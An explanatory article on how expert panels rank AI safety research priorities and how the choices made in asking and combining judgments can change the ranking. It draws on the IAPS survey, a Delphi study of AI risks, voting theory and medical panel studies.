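# Ranking AI safety research priorities with expert panels: how the method of asking and combining changes the result

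## Why AI safety priorities are ranked by panels, and which methods exist

AI safety research is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Among its many branches is interpretability, where researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Other researchers test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, or protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. These areas compete for the same money and small pool of skilled people, so anyone who funds the work or plans a career in it has to decide which areas to prioritize.

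Several groups have tried to set AI safety research priorities by asking a panel of experts to judge a list of items and combining the judgments into a ranking. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Expert Survey* that a ranking is useful because funding and trained researchers are scarce and nobody is sure which directions reduce the most risk per unit of effort. A ranking helps only with the uncertainty, but without one, they argue, funders and newcomers may follow the most visible labs. Paris Peace Forum (2026), after consulting researchers and funders in ten countries, likewise describes today's investments as made with little clarity. Funders already use expert advice. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, sets out its priorities for the year in *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) with input from academia, industry and nonprofits, and DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research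 agency, drew its research challenges partly from a workshop with eight frontier AI companies.

Experiments can't settle which AI safety research to prioritize. A drug trial can compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not, but nobody can run the next ten years twice, once with interpretability well funded and once without. Researchers can show that a technique works on today's models, but they have to judge how much harm it would prevent in later ones. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) used the word "opinion" for this middle ground between knowledge and speculation, where there is some basis for belief but not enough confirmation, and he thought it deserved methods of its own.

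### Why experts disagree

Two well-informed people may put the same research area at opposite ends of a list because they expect different futures, care about different things, or answered different questions without noticing. The MIT-Queensland Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks, and its results contain examples of all three reasons.

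In their forecasts, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths), for the years 2025 to 2030. Expected harm mostly clustered around the middle level, "substantial", but experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. Risks such as misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) have no historical record on which to base an estimate. An expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% and one who puts it at 30% will probably want different research even if they agree on everything else. Evidence could in principle lead them to agree, though some of it may arrive too late to be useful.

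More data will not settle disagreements about values. The same experts judged who should be responsible for addressing each risk, and they did not agree on whether suppliers of computing power and data should answer for risks from many interacting AI agents. Saeri and colleagues call this kind of disagreement largely normative, because it depends on how much blame one assigns to distant causes and who one thinks should be legally liable. A panel that has to compare research on preventing weapons misuse with research on preventing discrimination faces the same difficulty.

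Experts can also disagree because they read the question differently. One of the 24 risks was AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could suffer harm. The severity scale covered ten areas of harm, but none included harm to an AI system, so the organisers told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. When experts then assigned responsibility, some had harm to AI systems in mind and others harm to humans. AI welfare received low ratings, but the authors left these out of their main figures and warned readers not to conclude that the risk is unimportant. This kind of disagreement is the easiest to remove, because it only takes a better question.

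Panel organisers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, values or what the question means. Evidence helps with disagreements about facts, but organisers can do little more than report disagreements about values honestly, and disagreements about meaning call for clearer wording. A column of 1s and 5s looks the same in all three cases. Written reasons help to tell them apart, though a single answer can involve more than one kind. On the MIT-Queensland scale, for example, a million deaths, $100 billion in losses and the collapse of global democracy all counted as catastrophic, so a severity score combines a forecast, a view about which harms are equivalent and a guess at what the organisers meant.

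### Four ways of asking

Every ranking exercise has two parts, elicitation and aggregation, which are easy to confuse. Elicitation is how the organisers get a judgment from each expert. This includes the wording of the question, the scale, the order of the steps, and whatever the expert sees of other people's answers. Aggregation is the rule that combines the judgments into a single score or ranking.

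Either the way experts are asked or the way their scores are combined can change the result. Suppose three experts score research area A at 5, 5 and 1, and area B at 4, 4 and 4. B wins by the mean, 4.00 to 3.67, but A wins by the median (the middle score), 5 to 4. A can also win by the mean if the experts are asked differently. If the third expert reads the others' reasons before answering and scores A at 3 instead of 1, A's mean rises to 4.33.

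In a **one-off survey**, each expert fills in a questionnaire once, alone. *Health research priority setting in selected high income countries* (Bryant, Sanson-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) lists access to many and varied people as the method's main advantage, and the difficulty of writing questions that suit all of them as a drawback. Answering alone also keeps the experts' judgments independent. Dalkey points out that if the truth is a number and nobody can tell the better experts from the worse, the median is at least as close to the truth as half the panel's answers. For example, if the truth lies above the median, every answer below the median is further from the truth than the median is. But because the experts don't exchange views, one who misreads a question stays wrong, and nobody learns what a colleague knows. The IAPS survey, which O'Brien and colleagues ran for the Institute for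 AI Policy and Strategy, is of this type.

**The nominal group technique.** Experts who meet in person can exchange what they know, but the person who talks most tends to steer the group, and Dalkey found very little correlation between how much people talked and how much they knew. Delbecq and Van de Ven designed a meeting that gives everyone an equal turn. McMillan, King and Tully (2016) describe the steps in *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques*. Participants first write down ideas in silence for up to twenty minutes. A facilitator then collects one idea at a time from each person in turn, without discussion, until the ideas run out. The group clarifies the list and merges duplicates. Finally, each person privately ranks a few favourites, often five, with five points for the best, and the facilitator adds up the points. The technique suits a group that has to produce ideas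 as well as rank them, and it gives a result within hours. But everyone has to attend, and a junior participant may still hesitate to contradict a senior one in the discussion, so organisers usually keep each group fairly equal in status. Bryant and colleagues add that the tight structure can cut short discussion that would have improved an idea.

**The Delphi survey.** The Delphi survey also keeps one talker from dominating, by replacing the meeting with anonymous questionnaires. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces it to logicians and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in the early 1950s. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers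 ran from 50 to 5,000, and further rounds narrowed them to between 167 and 360. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gave the aim as the most reliable consensus of opinion, sought through repeated questionnaires with controlled feedback in between.

Dalkey later listed three features of Delphi: anonymous answers, repeated rounds in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own, and a statistical summary of the last round as the group's opinion. He wanted to limit the influence of dominant individuals, irrelevant talk and pressure to conform. In experiments with 14 groups of students, he found that anonymous feedback made group estimates more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made them less accurate. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published,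 called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended more rigorous questionnaires instead. In a variant called policy Delphi, the organisers encourage dissent and explore the reasons for it rather than seek consensus (Shang, 2023, *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*), which seems a better fit for disagreements about values.

Experts can also write a **jointly drafted consensus document**, which addresses a problem that is as much political as statistical. Companies and governments that compete over AI may still share an interest in safety research, but a table of average scores doesn't commit them to anything. A text signed by people from rival institutions at least shows what they can accept in common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a document of this kind,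 with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries who took part as individuals. Such documents are less precise than scores. O'Brien and colleagues observe that the 2025 edition did not explicitly rank research directions, and readers can't tell from agreed wording which topics everyone thinks are urgent and which ones nobody minded including.

Organisers often combine these methods. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, started from interviews and refined the results in a workshop.

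| Exercise | Published | Panel | Method | What the panel judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS survey, by O'Brien and colleagues | May 2025 | 53 experts | One-off online survey | 105 research areas, for importance and tractability |
| MIT-Queensland Delphi, by Saeri and colleagues | June 2026 | 272 experts | Delphi survey, three rounds | 24 AI risks, for severity, vulnerability and responsibility |
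| AI Security Priorities workshop, by Gekker and colleagues | July 2026 | More than 20 leaders and experts | Interviews and a workshop | AI security projects, for importance and cost-effectiveness |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | July 2026 | More than 100 contributors | Jointly drafted document | Research topics, without a numerical ranking |

### Ranking risks is not ranking research

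The last column of the table is important because the panels judged different things. Only the IAPS survey produced a numerical order of research areas. The MIT-Queensland panel scored dangers. Participants in the security workshop scored projects, some of which are hardly research. The project they rated most important, for example, is a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets.

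A risk should rank high if it is likely and severe, while a research area should rank high if progress in it would reduce harm (importance) and the available money would produce progress (tractability). These two rankings can differ greatly, as an invented example shows. Suppose risk A has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and risk B has a 5% chance of causing an equally bad one. The best project on A would cut its chance to 19.9%, and the same money spent on B would cut its chance to 4%. Risk A is four times as likely to cause a catastrophe, but spending the money on B would reduce the chance of one by ten times as much.

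Power centralisation, the concentration of wealth and control in the hands of those who own powerful AI, may be a real case. It came fourth for severity in the MIT-Queensland Delphi, and the experts still gave it an 11% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 on the assumption that companies and governments take pragmatic countermeasures. Yet Saeri and colleagues attribute much of its persistence to economies of scale and to feedback between commercial and political power, which safeguards built into a model cannot resolve. A funder of technical research may find little to buy there, however worried the panel is. (A funder of competition policy might find a good deal.)

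An important research area may still be a poor fit for the available budget. O'Brien and colleagues found eight areas that their experts rated as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. These included securing the supply chain for AI systems and eliciting latent knowledge (extracting information that a model has learned but does not include in its answers). The security exercise had a similar result. Irregular, the security company that co-wrote the study, notes in its summary, *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

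Risks and research areas do not match one to one. Better protection of model weights, for example, could reduce several risks at once, so a research area can deserve a high rank even if it doesn't correspond to the top-ranked risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking reflects perceived danger and does not analyze what it would cost to reduce each risk. They suggest a separate Delphi study on mitigations.

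### There is no answer key

Dalkey could measure his students' accuracy because he asked them questions with known answers, such as how many Texans voted for Kennedy in 1960. The bombing panel's estimates were never tested against a real outcome. A panel's ranking of research priorities is even harder to check, because an observer in 2036 will be able to see how much harm occurred under the funding that people chose, but not how much would have occurred under the funding they rejected. The ranking also rests partly on values, and the prevailing opinion in Dalkey's day was that value judgments cannot be true or accurate in any clear sense.

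He nevertheless proposed three checks for value judgments. The answers should not scatter evenly or split into two camps, feedback should draw them closer together, and two similar groups should reach similar results. These checks test stability, and an organiser can run them without knowing the right order. In his experiments on factual questions, agreement between pairs of groups rose steadily with group size.

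A stable ranking can still be wrong. Two panels from the same professional circle may share a mistake, and answers may converge because people dislike being the only one to disagree. It also seems too strict to treat a panel's split into two camps as a failure, since an honest disagreement about values could produce the same split.

Fairness is easier to examine, because a reviewer can spot a slanted procedure without knowing the true ranking. Irregular sells security testing and auditing to AI developers, its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, and several of the resulting priorities could expand its market. The authors disclosed this, and RAND's procedure required independent reviewers to consider whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could systematically favour such interests.

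Only some of a panel's judgments can be tested for accuracy. The MIT-Queensland probabilities cover the period to September 2030, so people will be able to compare some of them with events, although Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The nearest substitute for testing a ranking is to follow up what happened to the research the panel recommended. Health researchers have more practice at setting priorities than AI researchers do, but when Bryant and colleagues looked at eleven health exercises from four high-income regions, they found that none included a systematic assessment of its outcomes.

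## Defining the research areas and the criteria

Before experts can rank research areas, someone has to list the areas and decide what a high score means. The IAPS survey is a good case for examining how much these choices matter, because O'Brien and colleagues published the full list, the wording respondents saw and the average scores.

### How the IAPS survey worked

O'Brien and colleagues started from a 2024 review of open problems in language model safety by Anwar and colleagues. That autumn they went through their draft one-on-one with about 15 experts, who suggested additions, cuts and rewordings, and in December they tested the questionnaire on a small group. The final list had 105 research areas in 20 categories. All of them are technical and concern either the model itself or its immediate surroundings, such as the hardware it runs on. The list left out research on policy and governance,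 which therefore could not be ranked, however promising it was.

On 21 December 2024 the team invited 470 researchers, mainly people who had published in the listed areas. In February they invited 45 more for categories that had drawn few answers. By 4 March 2025, 53 of the 515 had rated at least one area. Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise, read a short description of each area in them, and rated their agreement with two statements about it from 1 to 5. They could also answer "I don't know" or skip an area.

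The importance statement was that solving an area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million in additional targeted funding over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's mean importance by its mean tractability and called the product, which could be at most 25, the area's "promise".

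| Place | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Evaluations of weapons-related abilities (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear) | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Evaluations of how well models deceive, scheme, persuade and understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
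| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

The top-ranked area is forecasting which new capabilities appear as models grow. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps without constant supervision. Four of the top five areas had three or four raters each.

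The ranking includes only 76 of the 105 areas. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the other 29 because two or fewer experts had rated their importance or their tractability. Of these, 24 make up five entire categories, covering fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. The invitations had been roughly balanced across categories, but the responses were not. Privacy research, for example, is missing because too few experts rated it, so its absence doesn't show that experts think little of it. Testing whether a model can automate AI research was also dropped, but it may well have ranked high, since the three other areas in its category all finished in the top five.

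Respondents also proposed 16 research directions that they could not find on the list, which O'Brien and colleagues took as a sign that the list did not cover the field. Including the 29 dropped areas, 45 directions have no rank.

### What the thresholds do to the order

Access control and interface hardening means limiting and checking which people and software can reach a model's weights. It tied for third of the 76 areas on importance and for 71st on tractability, which put it 44th on promise. The four experts who rated it thought it would prevent a lot of harm, but they doubted that spending $10 million over two years would make much progress.

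If the organisers had asked about $200 million over five years instead, and the average tractability score had risen from 2.75 to 4.25, the promise score for access control would have been 20.19, level with third place. They didn't ask the panel this, and a bigger budget would also raise the scores of other areas, so we can't know where access control would have ranked. But expensive engineering probably has more to gain from a larger budget than work that a few researchers can do on existing models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions disadvantage long and costly projects. For AI security, they recommend coordinated programmes that would cost more than $10 million and run for two to five years.

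The threshold in the importance statement also matters, because 100 deaths and 100 million deaths both count as severe harm. In an invented example, one area of research would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills 200 people from 10% to 5%. Another would cut the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people from 1% to 0.9%. An expert who reads the statement literally should agree more strongly about the accident research, because it lowers the total probability of severe harm far more. But the accident research would save an average of 10 lives a year (5% of 200), while the disaster research would save 1,000 (0.1% of a million). If the organisers had set the threshold at 100,000 deaths, the accident research would have scored close to nothing.

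Both thresholds are defensible, because O'Brien and colleagues wanted concrete numbers that experts from different backgrounds could use. Experts asked only about "important" research would have set their own thresholds, probably a different one each. But the resulting ranking is for a funder with about $10 million who wants to prevent events above a certain size, and a funder with a different budget or different concerns needs a different ranking.

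Cut-offs applied after the survey can change a list in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues wanted their published top 15 to include only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions. Two of the fifteen fall short on tractability, with 3.86 and 3.50. Two other areas in the full results, communication between AI agents and accommodating several value systems at once, meet the rule but are missing from the fifteen. The area with 3.50 is research into how language models reason, which got a perfect 5 for importance. Its place on the list depends on how strictly one applies the cut-off.

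### Total value, marginal value and neglectedness

The total value of a research area is the harm it would prevent if it succeeded completely. Its marginal value is the harm that the next grant would prevent. A funder with a fixed budget needs to know the marginal value. One area can have a higher total value than another but a lower marginal value, because the first researchers in an area usually take the easiest and most useful problems.

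**Neglectedness** means how little money and effort an area already receives compared with what it could use. It is a criterion because extra money can do more good in a neglected area. Suppose every doubling of spending on an area buys the same amount of progress. An extra $1 million raises spending by 20% in a $5 million area, but by only 1% in a $100 million area. Even if that progress is worth five times as much in the larger area, the extra million does nearly four times as much good in the smaller one.

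The IAPS importance statement concerns the total value of solving all of an area's core problems, while the tractability statement concerns the effect of additional money. Multiplying the two ratings does not quite give the marginal value of that money. An expert who believes that $10 million would bring measurable progress in an area, and that solving the area would prevent enormous harm, could honestly answer 5 to both, even if they also believe the money would achieve only one hundredth of the progress needed. The organisers could instead ask directly how much of the harm the $10 million would remove, but that question is harder, and some experts would probably refuse to answer it.

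O'Brien and colleagues did not ask respondents to score neglectedness, but they describe dangerous-capability evaluations as underfunded relative to their importance. This claim has less evidence behind it than the scores do. Five of the 31 respondents who prioritised such work wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle. By contrast, Gekker and colleagues included neglectedness in the AI Security Priorities workshop's cost-effectiveness score, which depends partly on how far others are already addressing an area.

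Scoring neglectedness as a separate criterion causes several problems. Experts who are asked what additional money would achieve may already have lowered their answer for a crowded area, in which case a separate score counts the crowding twice. Some areas also receive little money because good researchers looked at them and saw no way to make progress. The doubling rule fails where a project needs a minimum size to work. A half-built secure data centre protects nothing, so an underfunded area of that kind may need either $50 million or no money at all. Neglectedness scores also go out of date sooner than scores on the other criteria, since one large funder can change them in a single round of grants.

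### What the experts assume about the threat

A threat model describes who or what causes the harm, and how. O'Brien and colleagues defined how large the harm had to be but not its cause, so each expert had to assume one. Access control is one of the best investments for an expert who mainly fears that a foreign intelligence service will steal a model, but it does much less for one who fears harm from a model that its developer released on purpose.

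Two experts can agree completely about the research and still score it differently. For example, both might think that access control deserves a 5 if theft is the main danger and a 2 if it isn't, but one gives an 80% probability to theft being the main danger and the other gives it 20%. If they average over the possibilities, the first answers 4.4 (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2) and the second answers 2.6, so they appear to disagree about access control. An organiser who asked for a score under each threat model, and separately for the probability of each, would find that they disagree only about the probability.

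Evaluations raise a similar problem, because a test does not prevent any harm by itself. If a test shows that a model can help people build biological weapons, someone still has to hold the model back or add safeguards. In its statement, IAPS told experts to imagine that people had implemented the solutions. An expert could take this to mean only that developers run the tests, or that they also act on bad results, which would make evaluations much more valuable. Evaluations took so many of the top places that this is perhaps the ambiguity in the survey that most needed a line of explanation.

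Organisers can also narrow the threat model without noticing. Gekker and colleagues asked their participants to choose priorities "given the current threat landscape". That wording makes the answers easier to compare, but a participant who takes it literally will give low priority to research on dangers from models that nobody has built yet.

### Splitting and merging research areas

Research has no natural unit, so the organisers decide how finely to divide the field. The IAPS list has one item for debate, a technique where AI models criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge, but seven for interpretability, explainability and transparency. Those seven ranked from 13th, for checking whether interpretability methods are reliable, to 60th, for analysing features and circuits inside a model. Their promise scores average 13.5. A single merged item with that score would have ranked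 below 38 other areas, and a funder would have concluded that interpretability was a middling choice. The longer list is more useful here because it shows that the experts thought well of one kind of interpretability research and poorly of another.

Splitting a topic into narrow areas misleads readers who count places in the ranking. O'Brien and colleagues report as one of their main findings that six of the top ten areas concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities. If they had combined these six into a single item, five places would have opened up for other areas, including the interpretability research in 13th place. Two of the six, "Cyber evaluations" (fifth) and "Quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities" (ninth), are hard to tell apart, and the authors cite the same work by the UK's AI Security Institute as an example of both.

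The scores are more reliable than the count. IAPS respondents rated each area separately, so a high score for one kind of evaluation did not lower the score of another, and evaluations would probably have done well on a shorter list too. But splitting a topic still gives it a statistical advantage. With only three or four raters per item, averages vary a lot by chance, and a topic that appears six times has six chances to get a high average by luck.

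Merging items after the vote involves the same kind of judgment. Gekker and colleagues combined closely related priorities in their final lists where they thought it appropriate. This avoids giving one idea several places, but the organisers then have to decide how to score the combined item. If the two original items scored 4.6 and 3.8, the combined item could take the higher score or the average, 4.2, and that choice may move it many places in the ranking.

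### Partition dependence

People dividing something among the items on a list tend to spread it too evenly, so an item gets more in total when it is listed as several smaller ones. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

The effect can be very large. *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* (Xing, Williams and colleagues, 2020) repeats an experiment by Fox and colleagues in which participants divided a university's financial aid among income groups. Some participants saw five brackets for family incomes up to $75,000 and one for everything above. Others saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above it. The first group gave 94.7% of the money to families with incomes up to $75,000, and the second gave them 49.4%. The original figures were 95.9% and 47.7%. Both groups wanted to help poorer families most, and both could put anything from 0% to 100% in any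 bracket. In a second experiment, everyone saw both versions of the table and filled in the one assigned by the last digit of their student number. The effect still appeared, even though participants could see that the brackets were arbitrary.

Similarly, Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found across five studies that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split over whatever events the questioner lists. They suggest that people start by giving every event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it also appeared among top experts in decision analysis, whose work includes asking others for probabilities.

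Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model the reported probability as a weighted average of what the expert really believes, the pull of the partition, and the expert's answers to earlier questions. If we leave out the earlier answers, a simple version is

reported probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × 1/n

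where n is the number of categories and w is the strength of the pull. On the form that Saeri and colleagues used, with its five levels of harm, n was 5. Take an expert who believes that a risk has a 5% chance of being catastrophic, and suppose that w is 0.3. The expert reports 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20%, which is 9.5%. Now split the catastrophic level into two, each with a believed probability of 2.5%. The expert reports 6.75% for each half, or 13.5% in total. The chance of catastrophe has gone up by four percentage points because somebody added a line to the form. (The value of w is invented, and for well-informed experts it may be much smaller.)

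Other experiments have produced weaker effects or none. In *Developmental change in partition dependent resource allocation behavior*, Williams, Zax and colleagues (2020) asked people to share out food tokens fairly among four zoo animals, two with their own boxes and two sharing a box. Young children gave too much to the animals with their own boxes, but adults did not, even when the number of tokens made an equal division impossible. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, a preregistered study with 603 Americans, Ding and Feldman (2025) confirmed most of an earlier set of findings about probabilities, generally with smaller effects, but found no consistent support for a finding about choosing between bets. A panel dividing $100 million among research areas is in a situation more like the financial aid experiment, because it lacks the kind of obvious fairness standard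 that adults in the zoo animal study could follow.

Partition dependence is therefore mainly a problem for exercises in which experts divide up a budget, 100 points or a probability. The IAPS respondents rated each area separately, and 52 of the 53 gave at least one area a 4 or more on both questions. Separate ratings avoid the pull towards an equal split, but they let an expert rate every area as important, which doesn't help a funder choose.

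### Votes, points and clones

Splitting an area can also change the winner when experts vote, even if none of them changes their mind. Suppose ten experts each name the one area they would fund first. Six name interpretability and four name evaluations, so interpretability wins. An organiser then splits interpretability into two items, finding circuits in a model and testing whether interpretability methods work, and the six supporters divide equally between them. Evaluations now win with four votes against three for each interpretability item, although six of the ten experts would still rather fund either kind of interpretability than evaluations.

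The Borda count produces the opposite error. Each expert ranks all the items, and an item gets one point for every item below it on each ballot. This time six experts put evaluations first and four put interpretability first, so evaluations win 6 points to 4. After the split, every expert ranks the circuits item directly above the testing item.

| Ballots | Order | Evaluations | Circuits | Testing methods |
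|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experts | Evaluations, circuits, testing | 6 × 2 = 12 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 0 |
| 4 experts | Circuits, testing, evaluations | 0 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Total | | 12 | 14 | 4 |

Circuits research wins, although six of the ten experts prefer evaluations to it. The testing item scores badly itself, but it gives circuits research an extra point on every ballot. An organiser who wanted interpretability to win could add a slightly worse version of it to the list. I guess this happens more often because someone enthusiastic about a topic helped write the list and knew its subdivisions well.

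Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recalls running for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, to split her vote, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Tideman defines clones as two or more options such that no voter ranks an outside option between them or level with any of them. A voting rule has **independence of clones** if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from the group of clones, and never changes which outside option wins if one does. Voting for a single option and the Borda count both lack this property.

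Some rules have this property, including the alternative vote. Under it, the organisers strike out the item with the fewest first places, pass its ballots to the next choice on each, and repeat until one item has a majority. In the single-vote example, if the supporters of each interpretability item put the other one second, interpretability wins by 6 to 4 whichever of the two is struck out first. In the Borda example, evaluations have six first places and win at once. But Tideman points out that the alternative vote has a serious fault, since an item can lose because a voter ranked it higher.

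Research areas are rarely exact clones, because some expert will usually like one half much better than the other. But the examples apply more as two items become more similar, and the organisers can look for similar pairs before anyone votes.

### Checking the list before it goes out

Most of these problems are cheap to find in a draft and hard to repair once the scores are in. An organiser can check the following:

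- Read every description next to its neighbours. In the IAPS list, the description of data centre security includes encrypted computation, secure enclaves, anomaly detection and supply chain verification, and each of these also appears in another area of the same category. Those other areas finished between 23rd and 61st, so someone with a proposal for secure enclaves can't tell which score applies to it.
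- Ask whether a funder could pay for one item without paying for the other. If not, merge them.
- Have a few people from outside the team explain what a 1 and a 5 would mean for one item. They should all name the same kind of harm, budget and period, and make the same assumptions about current spending and about who acts on the results.
- Send the draft round for additions before the rating starts. The organisers of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sent theirs to all conference participants and revised it over several rounds. A blank line at the end of the final questionnaire, as in the IAPS survey, brings in good ideas too late for anyone else to rate them.
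- Work out how many ratings each item will get. The IAPS respondents made 546 assessments, or about five per area. For ten per area with the same effort, the list would have had to shrink to about 55.
- Write down the rules for merging items and for cut-offs before seeing any scores.
- If the panel is large enough, give a random half of it a coarse list and the other half a fine one. A claim that evaluations dominate the field is much safer if it holds on both.

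## Choosing the experts and what each may rate

Once the list is settled, the organisers have to decide who will score it. Most of the good evidence on how much this choice matters comes from medicine, where researchers have asked different kinds of doctor to rate the same treatments. People who provide a treatment usually rate it more highly than people who don't.

### Different doctors, different ratings

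*Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter, Adams and Shekelle, 1995) compares two nine-member panels that RAND ran in 1990 and 1991 on spinal manipulation for low-back pain. One panel had only chiropractors, who practise manipulation, and the other had both chiropractors and medical doctors. Panellists read descriptions of patients and rated how appropriate manipulation would be on a nine-point scale, first alone and then jointly with the panel. The chiropractors rated 1,570 descriptions (Shekelle, Adams and colleagues, 1992, *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back Pain*).

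Coulter and colleagues found that the chiropractors' panel was more likely to call manipulation appropriate, but that both panels called it inappropriate more often than appropriate.

Two panels of nine people can differ by chance, whatever their professions. *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) instead compared the members of a single panel. Its nine members had rated surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. Three of them were vascular surgeons, who perform the operation. Across 782 patient descriptions, the surgeons' ratings for appropriateness averaged 5.1 and the other six doctors' averaged 4.5. Across 221 descriptions that the panel also rated for necessity, the averages were 6.8 and 5.8.

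The panel's average rating for necessity is 6.1 with three surgeons and six others, but would have been 6.5 with six surgeons and three others, even if each group's average stayed the same. Herrin and colleagues warn that a panel's summary score can hide marked disagreement between well-defined groups of practitioners.

The largest of these studies was an experiment in England. In *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) analysed ratings by 346 family doctors and mental health professionals in 20 groups. The participants rated four treatments, including cognitive behavioural therapy and antidepressants, for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain. The organisers recruited the mental health professionals from a section of the psychiatrists' professional college and an association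 of behavioural and cognitive psychotherapists.

Panellists' profession made more difference to their ratings than their age or sex. In Carpenter and colleagues' model of the first-round ratings, family doctors rated cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did, on a scale from 1 to 9, but rated antidepressants about 0.3 points higher. So the mental health professionals favoured particular treatments, mainly ones that many of them practised, rather than giving higher ratings in general.

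Researchers in the same programme also compared the published research with the verdicts of the sixteen groups that met in person. The verdicts agreed with the research in 51% of 192 scenarios, and groups made up only of family doctors agreed with it more often than mixed groups did. This casts doubt on the assumption that adding specialists makes a panel more accurate. However, we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the specialists knew things from practice that the trials had missed or overrated their own treatments.

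A stake can also make people rate more harshly. Campbell (1999), in *The effect of panel membership and feedback on ratings*, asked health-care managers and family doctors in the United Kingdom to rate 240 possible indicators of primary care quality. The managers gave significantly higher ratings than the doctors, whose work the indicators would measure. In the second round, participants who saw both professions' ratings changed their own under the influence of the other profession.

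Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments*, reviewed 22 medical studies of differences within groups and 30 of differences between groups. Practitioners favoured the procedures they performed, and people subject to performance criteria criticised those criteria more than others did. The review found little general evidence that participants' characteristics other than specialty influence the result, and no clear pattern by country. Hutchings and Raine prefer groups that mix specialties because such groups can consider a wider range of opinions.

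A researcher whose job is building dangerous-capability tests is like the surgeon, and an engineer whose company would have to pass those tests is like the family doctor facing quality indicators. They might push the score for evaluations in opposite directions, even though both would describe their field as AI safety. An organiser should therefore record panellists' jobs and employers as well as their fields.

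### Deciding the mix

A mixed panel still needs proportions. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing the outcomes that clinical trials should measure, warns that where groups disagree, the final list depends on how many people from each group took part. Patients, for instance, are more likely than health professionals to rate an outcome as essential. An organiser can weight each group's score, but the handbook notes that nobody has established what the weights should be. (Weights for individual experts are a separate matter.)

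Inviting equal numbers from each profession can produce an unequal panel, because some professions are more likely to take part. In the English experiment, 5.8% of the family doctors invited to the meetings took part in the first round, against 15.5% of the mental health professionals. If the organisers had invited the same number of each and accepted everyone who replied, about 73% of the panel would have been mental health professionals. Carpenter and colleagues avoided this by fixing the numbers for each profession in the mixed groups.

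AI safety exercises face the same problem, since people who care about a topic are more likely to answer a survey about it. An organiser can set a target for each group, keep inviting people until the smallest group reaches its target, and publish each group's scores next to the combined ones. Readers who prefer a different mix can then work out their own result. For example, if an area scores 4.5 among academics and 3.5 among company staff, a panel with equal numbers gives it 4.0, and a panel with four academics for every company employee gives it 4.3.

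### Do different groups of AI experts want different research?

It would help to know how far AI researchers, safety specialists, company staff and funders disagree about research priorities, but the published rankings offer little evidence. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier expert surveys and found some covering governance practices and general attitudes to AI safety, but none that ranked technical research areas, so there were no rankings by different groups to compare.

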